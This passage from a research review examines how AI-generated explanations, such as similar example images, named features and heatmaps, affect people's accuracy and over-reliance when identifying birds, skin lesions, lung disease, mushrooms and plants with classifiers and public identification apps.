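All participants, including those without AI, first saw three labelled photographs of each species. The experiment therefore measured what labels and features add for people who have just studied examples. No group saw nearest neighbours during the task, so the experiment can't show whether named features help more than example photographs.

Unlike the other groups, the two feature groups also received instructions that explained all six features, with pictures of the relevant body parts, and stated which species each feature indicates. A person could read that Savannah sparrows have striped chests, ignore the AI, and classify many of the birds correctly. When the label predictor received the right values for all six features, it classified all 59 test photographs correctly, so the instructions contained enough information to do very well.

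A group given the written guide but no AI would show how much of the gain came from the guide. Without such a group, the feature groups' advantage over unaided people includes both the AI's help and whatever the guide taught them about sparrows. Even if much of the gain came from the guide, that would be useful to designers of bird apps, because a few lines of text are easy to add. Written rules also helped the vision-language model in *SARE*.

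The AI's features were often wrong, partly because of how the researchers named them. They trained one detector on the annotation "brown crown", which describes colour, but showed it to participants as "crested head", defined as a tuft of feathers. Another detector learned the colour of the nape, but they labelled it as an eyebrow. On the test photographs, only about 60% of the features that the model reported matched the annotations. In an exploratory analysis, such errors seemed to make people who could not edit the features less willing to follow a correct label, while people who could edit them were hardly affected. Better detectors might therefore have produced a larger gain.

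The groups were not fully random either. The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, most of them for failing attention checks, and 130 of those who failed were in the group without AI. The people who remained in that group were probably more attentive than average, which would make the gains from AI look smaller than they are. After the first 400 recruits, the researchers also assigned people to whichever groups needed more participants, but the results were the same for the first 400 alone.

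### Examples against feature highlights

None of these image experiments directly compares how examples and highlighted features affect reliance. Chen and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in two prediction tasks without images. Highlighting the features behind a prediction increased over-reliance, while people who saw similar examples made better decisions.

One task was to decide from a census record in the Adult dataset whether a person's income was above a certain level. People can compare two of these records line by line, and they have some idea of how education or age relates to income. When they compare images of two terns, most of the difficulty is in finding the differences. The result is a reason to test examples against highlights on birds, but it is a weak basis for predicting the outcome of that test.

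Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, used the income task to test whether multimodal models could replace human participants. They adapted five published studies on different uses of explanations, gave the materials to 14 models, and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. If this worked well, a designer could compare dozens of displays cheaply before recruiting anyone.

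The models don't need to match people's scores exactly. If $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are people's average scores with two displays, and $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ are the model's errors in reproducing them, the order is sure to survive when

$$|\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j|<|\mu_i-\mu_j|.$$

A stand-in model that overestimates every display by ten points still ranks them correctly. But the fixed and editable sparrow features differed by one point, so a slight bias towards the lower-scoring one could reverse their order.

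Kenny and colleagues report that all the models' rankings tended to agree with the human rankings, and that those from OpenAI and Qwen models generally agreed most. In the study on improving a classifier, 12 of the 14 models' rankings correlated positively with the human one, but only five of these correlations were statistically distinguishable from zero. That study compared only three kinds of explanation, so a random ranking would have a 50% chance of correlating positively. The researchers see the method as a complement to user tests.

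Their argument also assumes that the explanations being compared differ in kind, as when one group sees an explanation and another sees none. Predicted-class and probable-class examples are both rows of labelled photographs, so they do not differ in this way. The models in the income task read its records as text, but a model standing in for a birdwatcher would have to notice and overlook the same details in a photograph as a person does.

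Liu and colleagues had tried a simpler stand-in for this purpose. They trained a network only on the workers' similarity judgements and let it choose between the two examples on the screen. For butterflies and moths, it scored 87.5% with both the ordinary network's neighbours and the human-aligned ones that people later saw, whereas people scored 60.5% with the ordinary neighbours and 95.3% with the human-aligned ones. On chest X-rays, it scored higher with the human-aligned neighbours, but by less than the 15 points that people gained.

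## Studies with specialists, mushroom identification and public identification apps

Most participants in the experiments so far were lay people who lost nothing by accepting a wrong label. Doctors, by contrast, have years of training and their mistakes can harm patients, while mushroom pickers can poison themselves. Seeing similar pictures helped doctors diagnose lung disease but not skin lesions, and it helped people judge mushrooms in a game. There is plenty of evidence on how often public apps such as iNaturalist are right, but hardly any on whether the photographs beside a suggestion help people notice when it is wrong.

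### Similar images for diagnosing skin lesions

An ordinary classifier can name only the classes it learned, but a search can return a photograph with any diagnosis in the collection. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval*, Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018) applied networks trained on three diagnoses to a collection with eight. Using retrieval instead of class probabilities roughly doubled a standard measure of ranking quality, from 0.184 to 0.368 in one test and from 0.198 to 0.403 in another. Overall, retrieval was about as accurate as the networks' probabilities, and the researchers thought it might help clinicians more.

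Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, compared the two on 302 people from 41 countries. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. They looked at magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions and chose from seven diagnoses, three of them malignant. Each batch of 28 photographs had four lesions of each kind. People diagnosed them first without help and then with one of four kinds of support:

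| Support | Effect on accuracy | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.6 s |
| AI's probability for each diagnosis | 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 s |
| AI's probability that the lesion is malignant | No improvement | 5.2 s |
| Similar images with known diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 s |
| Share of 511 earlier human raters choosing each diagnosis | Improvement | 4.5 s |

For each lesion, the similar-images display showed the four closest training images from each of the seven diagnoses, 28 in all. The correct diagnosis was therefore always among those shown, whereas a bird display limited to five species may omit the correct one.

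People who saw similar images also got a second look at the photograph but didn't improve, which suggests that a second look doesn't raise accuracy by itself. Their lack of improvement is probably not just due to too little data. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from AI probabilities was 11.5 to 15.2 points, and about as many people used similar images, so a gain of more than about three points would probably have been noticeable.

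People also made little use of the similar images. The website was designed mainly for phones and tablets, so people had to enlarge the thumbnails to see any detail. They enlarged few, and even fewer as the test went on.

Tschandl and colleagues conclude that good AI support makes doctors more accurate than either doctors or AI alone, but their evidence doesn't quite show this for individual doctors. In batches with equal numbers of each diagnosis, doctors who saw the AI's probabilities scored 77.0%, while the AI alone should score about 77.7%, its average accuracy across the seven diagnoses. The results support the claim better when many doctors' answers are combined with the AI's probabilities, which scored 81.0% on 600 images, compared with 76.9% for the AI alone and 73.7% for the doctors' combined answers.

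### Similar CT scans for diagnosing lung disease

Retrieval did much better for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs and are hard to tell apart on CT scans. Choe, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis*, had eight readers diagnose 80 patients from their scans. According to AuntMinnie's *Image search engine boosts chest CT diagnostic accuracy*, the readers included chest specialists, radiology residents and doctors from outside radiology. They read the scans first without retrieval, then again two weeks later with the three most similar scans in the database, each shown with its diagnosis.

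Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9%, or about 95 more correct diagnoses out of 640. All eight readers improved. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 72.8% for usual interstitial pneumonia and from 42.9% to 61.6% for nonspecific interstitial pneumonia, the two diseases for which the researchers report separate gains. Readers also agreed with one another more. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, rose from 0.32 to 0.47.

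Two other studies of lung scans had similar results. In one, *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022), accuracy rose from 34.7% to 42.2% and reading time fell by 31%, according to Health Imaging's *Content-based AI system decreases read times by 31% while increasing accuracy*. Contextflow, a company in Vienna, is one of the institutions behind that study.

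*Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (2025) reports a rise from 35.7% to 53.6%, which it describes only as a trend. Two residents and one expert read scans from 14 patients for this comparison, so the difference is seven or eight readings. Retrieval cut reading time from 104 to 54 seconds but raised research time from 31 to 81 seconds. If the two times are separate, the total was 135 seconds with or without retrieval.

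These lung studies have a weaker design than the skin study. In the Choe and 2025 studies, readers assessed the same patients first without retrieval and then with it, so some of the improvement may come from reading the scans a second time. That seems unlikely to explain all of a 15-point gain, especially after a two-week gap, but a control group that read the scans twice without retrieval would have settled the question.

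### Why retrieval helped with lungs but not with skin

Neither the skin nor the lung display named a diagnosis as the AI's answer, and both gave the diagnosis of each retrieved case. The important difference is probably in how the search chose the cases:

| | Skin lesions | Lung disease |
|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses | 7 | 4 |
| Retrieved cases | Four nearest from each diagnosis | Three nearest overall |
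| What the labels alone reveal | Nothing | Which diagnoses are common among the nearest cases |
| Basis of similarity | General network features | Amount and position of known disease patterns |
| Readers' accuracy without help | About 64% | 46.1% |

If the three nearest lung scans all come from patients with usual interstitial pneumonia, the labels alone give a reader a strong hint about the diagnosis. The skin-lesion display showed the same set of labels every time (four melanomas, four moles and so on), so doctors had to judge for themselves which of the seven groups matched best. It used the network's features to find the pictures but removed most of what those features implied about the diagnosis.

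The lung studies therefore can't show how much the pictures helped, because three diagnoses in plain text might have produced much of the same gain. The skin study has the opposite limitation. The group with AI probabilities learned which diagnosis the AI favoured, while the group with similar images did not. Most changes of mind in the probability group were switches to the AI's top diagnosis. Comparing these two groups doesn't show how much similar images help people who also see the AI's diagnosis.

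The measure of similarity may also have mattered. The lung search by Choe and colleagues compared scans by the amounts of six patterns that radiologists already look for, such as ground-glass opacity (a hazy area on the scan), so a radiologist can see why two scans match. A search based on general network features may return matches that a radiologist can't explain. In the chest X-ray experiment by Liu and colleagues, lay people did better with neighbours from a network trained on human judgements of similarity.

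Readers of lung scans also had more room to improve than doctors diagnosing skin lesions, and they were probably more patient. They spent over a minute on each scan and may have been happy to look at three more, while the doctors took under six seconds per lesion and had less reason to study 28 thumbnails.

### Wrong advice to doctors

Expertise only partly protected people from wrong predictions. In a follow-up with 155 people, Tschandl and colleagues altered some of the AI's probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. People's accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 points with the normal probabilities and fell by a median of 6.3 points with the altered ones. Doctors at every level of experience were susceptible to the altered probabilities.

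The main study is somewhat reassuring about experts, who switched from their first diagnosis 14.7% of the time, compared with 26.0% for the least experienced group. When experts disagreed with the AI, they deferred to it 54% of the time when unsure and 30% when confident. However, the researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered, and a doctor can answer quickly for other reasons.

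The follow-up used only probabilities, so it didn't test the effect of misleading similar images. The lung results don't isolate that effect either, because the overall figures combine patients whose retrieved cases had the right diagnosis with patients whose retrieved cases did not. Readers could have done much better on the first group and slightly worse on the second, and that loss could matter more to a hospital than the average result.

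*Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested other kinds of explanation on 85 healthcare practitioners, who read chest X-rays with correct and incorrect AI advice. Written explanations led to significant over-reliance, and adding a heatmap reduced it. Morrison and colleagues had concluded that pictures mislead people more than sentences do, but their pictures showed whole birds of a similar species. A heatmap that highlights the wrong part of a lung can instead make people doubt an incorrect written explanation.

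### Experts also find it hard to compare pictures

Specialists may know far more than lay people and still be poor at matching pictures. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2016) showed people pairs of bumblebee images from field guides and asked whether both showed the same species. The comparator in *PCNN* does the same task with birds. Experts and non-experts had similar accuracy, below 60% overall, while the comparator was right on about 94% of its bird pairs. The human and comparator results aren't directly comparable, because bumblebees and birds may differ in difficulty, but the experts' low accuracy makes it risky to assume that they can make good use of a row of nearest neighbours.

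The experts did give more consistent answers when images were repeated, and they were more cautious about committing to a definite answer. An expert who says "can't tell" would probably do less harm than a lay person who accepts the label, although an accuracy score may not reflect this difference.

In a later study, *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images*, Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2018) asked people licensed to survey great crested newts to sort online photographs of newts into species. All of them recognised the native species, but they agreed poorly with one another, and more experienced people were not more accurate.

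Telling people what to look for may work better. Tschandl and colleagues noticed that their network relied more on the surrounding skin when it diagnosed actinic keratosis, a lesion caused by sun damage. Doctors tend to focus on the lesion and miss the skin around it. When the researchers pointed out this clue to 189 medical students, their accuracy on these lesions rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

Accuracy across all seven diagnoses also rose, from 55.2% to 59.1%. Actinic keratoses made up six of the 25 test images, so the gain on them accounts for nearly all of the overall rise. The students therefore didn't make more mistakes on other lesions, as they would have if they had started calling everything actinic keratosis. Practice might explain part of the gain, but it should have helped with the other diagnoses too. The lesson was one sentence long, and the students could apply it without a neighbour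 or an AI label.

### Edible and poisonous mushrooms

Mushroom picking is risky because some deadly species look like edible ones. The parasol mushroom is edible, but about 30 grams of the similar-looking death cap can kill. A group of computer scientists and psychologists in Austria ran three experiments with Forestly, a fictional mushroom identification app, and summarised them in *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*.

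The app used a ResNet-50. All participants saw the model's most probable species, a percentage for each, whether each species is edible, and an overall edibility score. Some also saw nearest neighbours and a GradCAM heatmap. Those who didn't were a proper control group, which the *PCNN* experiment lacked. Because everyone could already see the rival species, the explanations could help only by adding to that information.

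In the first experiment, 410 people judged mushrooms online. Those shown neighbours and heatmaps made significantly more correct decisions. Some participants also received a short lesson on how the AI worked, but this had no significant effect.

Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, repeated the comparison at an arts festival in Linz. Visitors looked for model mushrooms in an artificial indoor forest and scanned them with a tablet. Among the 328 people with usable results, those who saw explanations again did better. The explanations had no significant effect on how much people trusted the app, so trust ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

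Neither experiment could separate the effect of the neighbours from that of the heatmap. Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) did so in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, an online study with 501 people. One group saw no explanation, and each of the other groups saw either GradCAM heatmaps, nearest neighbours or highlighted regions linked to named concepts. Neighbours improved decisions the most. This fits with comments at the festival, where most people who had seen both the neighbours and the heatmap said they mainly looked at the neighbours.

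The effect varied a lot between mushrooms. Humer and colleagues found that explanations seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one. The researchers chose the test photographs by hand and made sure that some explanations looked "concerning" and others "reassuring". Only two mushrooms combined a wrong classification with concerning neighbours, and the neighbour group did much better on those two.

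Some wrong labels come with neighbours that look clearly different from the photo, like the lorikeets shown for a bee eater. These may be rare in a forest, where the dangerous mistakes involve species that look alike. The average gain depends on how many mistakes of each kind the researchers' choice of mushrooms produced. If more of the wrong labels had come with neighbours that made them look right, the examples could easily have helped less, or done harm.

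### Naming a mushroom, judging it edible and picking it

Participants in these experiments judged whether each mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it up. Neither judgement requires identifying the species correctly. Someone who mistakes one edible species for another will still be right about its edibility, and someone who leaves a death cap behind is safe even if they mistake it for another poisonous species.

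The AI's top species can also be a bad guide to whether a mushroom is safe to eat. Suppose an app gives a 40% probability to an edible species, and 35% and 25% to two poisonous ones. The top species is edible, but the probabilities add up to a 60% chance that the mushroom is poisonous. If the mushroom turns out to be the edible species, the app's answer counts as accurate, even though eating the mushroom on that basis would have been reckless.

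Even a person who is fairly sure that a mushroom is edible may be right to leave it. If $p$ is the probability that it is poisonous, $B$ is the benefit of eating an edible one and $L$ is the harm from a poisonous one, picking makes sense only when

$$(1-p)B>pL,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{B}{B+L}.$$

If being poisoned is 1,000 times as bad as a good meal is good, picking a mushroom is worthwhile only when the probability that it is poisonous is below about 0.1%. Someone who is 98% sure that a mushroom is edible should therefore answer "edible" but not pick it.

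*Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* gives this possible difference between judging and picking as the reason for asking two questions. But if the scoring counts every edible mushroom left behind as a mistake, a sensible forager would score badly. Overall correctness also doesn't show whether nearest-neighbour examples make foraging safer. That would require separate counts of the poisonous mushrooms people took and the edible ones they left.

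The participants also faced no real danger. At the festival, players who picked a poisonous mushroom saw a stew with green vapour and skulls. People picking mushrooms to eat might compare the pictures more carefully, or might refuse far more mushrooms regardless of the pictures.

### What users of a bird app want

Merlin is a free bird-identification app with over a million downloads. It lists species that match a photograph or recording, with example photographs and sounds for each, so its users already have pictures of the other possible species. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) describes the app as generally low-stakes.

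*Help Me Help the AI* reports hour-long interviews with 20 Merlin users, from people who knew nothing about birds to ornithologists. The researchers showed them three real identifications: one correct, one with a mistake an experienced birder might make, and one with a mistake a person wouldn't make. Each came with four mock explanations: a heatmap, similar photographs of the predicted species, a list of named features, and matching parts of photographs.

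Participants preferred the named features and matching parts, which they found closer to how people identify birds. One birder questioned the use of heatmaps and example photographs, asking, "Does it make you take a different photo?" Before seeing any explanations, eight of the 20 participants had asked to see the AI's confidence.

Fourteen people said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves, twice as many as said they would use them to decide when to trust the app. The paper cites experiments by Goyal and colleagues and by Pazzani and colleagues in which explanations helped non-experts learn to tell birds apart. In those experiments, people chose between only two species, which is easier than most identification in the field.

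Participants also said that they would feel more confident if the example photographs looked similar to their own. Relying on that similarity can lead people to accept wrong labels when the examples come from the predicted class, but the interviews can't show how often this happens. People can't report mistakes they never noticed, and none of the 20 participants used the explanations to identify birds in their own photographs. They were also active users who volunteered, so they may be more interested in learning than someone who just wants a bird's name.

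### Suggestions on iNaturalist and Pl@ntNet

On iNaturalist, people upload photographs of plants and animals, and other users help to name them. *The Field Automatic Insect Recognition-Device* describes iNaturalist's display as one main AI suggestion and eight alternatives. A record becomes "Research Grade" when at least two out of three users support the same name. Pl@ntNet is a similar service for plants.

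Tests of the apps alone give quite different accuracies:

| Photographs | App | First suggestion right |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in Canadian survey plots | Flora Incognita | 79.2% |
| Plants in Canadian survey plots | iNaturalist | 66.5% |
| Flowers of wild Irish plants | Pl@ntNet | 88.21% |
| Leaves of wild Irish plants | Pl@ntNet | 80.36% |

The Canadian figures come from *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* (2026), which used 5,291 photographs of 119 species and gives expert accuracy in such surveys as 90% to 95%. The Irish figures come from *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications* (2023). In the Canadian plots, combining several photographs of the same plant raised iNaturalist's accuracy by 6%. iNaturalist's accuracy of 66.5% is below the roughly 71% at which the two displays in *PCNN* worked equally well, so rival species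 might be worth showing in the app if its users reacted to them as people did in that experiment.

A high confidence score doesn't guarantee that an app has named the right species. *Extracting secondary data from citizen science images reveals host flower preferences* (2024) compared Pl@ntNet's first suggestion with expert identifications of flowers in photographs of a wasp. When the app's score was above 0.8, only 75% of its species names matched the experts'. *Investigating key drivers influencing AI-based detection and identification of plants* (2026) also found that giving a more precise location increased mistakes on plants not established in the area.

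Leafsnap, an older app, retrieved photographs of similar leaves and left the user to decide which species matched. According to *Automated plant species identification* (2018), the right species came first about 73% of the time and was among the top five 96.8% of the time. To do better than the app's first suggestion, users would have had to pick the right species in more than about 75% of the cases where it was in the top five. The figures don't measure how often users chose correctly.

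Records from iNaturalist provide only indirect evidence of how people used suggestions. *Identification challenges of Castilleja (Orobanchaceae) on iNaturalist* (2024) examined a group of wildflowers with several look-alike species. Records that began with an AI suggestion took a median of 3.5 days to reach Research Grade, compared with more than seven days for the rest. The suggestions may not explain this difference, because users may well have chosen them more often for easy plants, which other people would have confirmed quickly anyway.

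Faster agreement can also mean that people agree on a mistake. *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* (2022) describes users confirming wrong names from the AI, which typically suggested European or North American species for snails photographed in Brazil. If two people accept the same wrong suggestion, the record can become Research Grade even though neither has added independent evidence. *Quantifying error in occurrence data* (2023) notes the same concern but cites work in which the AI influenced later identifications less than people had assumed.

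These records can't isolate the effect of the photographs because they don't show whether a user looked at them, compared them with the plant, or just tapped the first name. The app's developers could measure the effect fairly easily by hiding the photographs from a random half of users and having specialists who can't see the app's suggestions check the names from both groups. The test would need to include many look-alike species, because an average over all records would mostly reflect common plants that the app already names correctly.
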